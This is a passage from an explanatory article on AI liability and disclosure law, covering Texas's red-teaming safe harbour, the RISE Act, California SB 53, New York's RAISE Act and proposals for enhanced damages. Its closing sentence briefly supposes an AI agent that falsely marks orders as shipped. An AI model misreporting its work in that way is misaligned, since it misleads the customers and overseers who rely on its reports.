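Texas has enacted a much narrower version in its AI statute, which took effect in January 2026. A company can avoid the statute's penalties if it discovered the violation through its own testing, including red-teaming. Only the state's attorney general can seek those penalties, so the defence does not limit an injured person's claim for damages.

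The RISE Act would directly reward disclosure, but it could leave victims without compensation. If a hospital doctor carefully follows the published instructions for a diagnostic tool, and the tool makes a documented error that injures a patient, the patient may recover nothing, because the developer is immune and the doctor was not careless. A fairer safe harbour would protect a company that disclosed a flaw from punitive damages but leave it liable for the patient's actual losses.

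### Compulsory testing and reporting

A company cannot avoid a lawsuit by staying silent if the law requires disclosure. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers of the models that take the most computing power to train, with heavier duties for those with revenue above $500 million a year. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* explains that these larger developers must publish a safety framework, and that all covered developers must publish a transparency report before releasing a new model. All covered developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public.

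Victims would not see those reports. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that they are exempt from public records requests, although the state may share them with other authorities. The state must start publishing anonymised annual summaries by 1 January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. The exemption does not stop a claimant from demanding the same facts from the developer in a lawsuit, but the claimant first has to know that those facts exist.

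New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither statute lets injured people sue over a breach. The EU AI Act requires more testing. Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and report serious incidents.

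*The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that California was right to choose reporting over liability. For years, companies did not have to report most cyberattacks, so insurers had too little data to price the risk or identify which precautions worked. Schwarcz and Wolff expect that under greater AI liability, insurers would similarly help companies limit their legal exposure without making the systems much safer. This prediction rests on an analogy, but their earlier interviews give it some support.

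Reporting laws have to make failing to report a flaw cost a company more than reporting it. SB 53 limits penalties to $1 million, even for incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. A developer facing $200 million in claims might prefer to risk the penalty. General Motors had a legal duty to report safety defects within days but failed to report its faulty ignition switch for years.

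Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could increase the damages against a developer that injured someone and had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm. If courts tripled the damages in the example of the undiscovered flaw, staying ignorant would cost the developer $6 million, compared with $4.5 million for testing. Ramakrishnan would also consider similar penalties for developers that did not employ independent evaluators, and personal liability for directors after a catastrophe. These measures would not harm victims and might help them. But a developer might still gamble that nobody would trace the harm to its model, and larger damages would not deter a company that ordinary damages would already bankrupt.

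For these reasons, Ramakrishnan concludes that liability must be combined with regulation before release that gives independent experts or officials the power to check that developers are investigating their risks properly. In 2024 Ramakrishnan had argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI and that detailed rules might be premature, but now considers the danger more immediate.

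Regulation of this kind would target catastrophes and a handful of large developers. The regulator would probably never hear about an agent that falsely marks a few orders as shipped, so the incentive to find such flaws would still depend mainly on customers, competitors and lawsuits.
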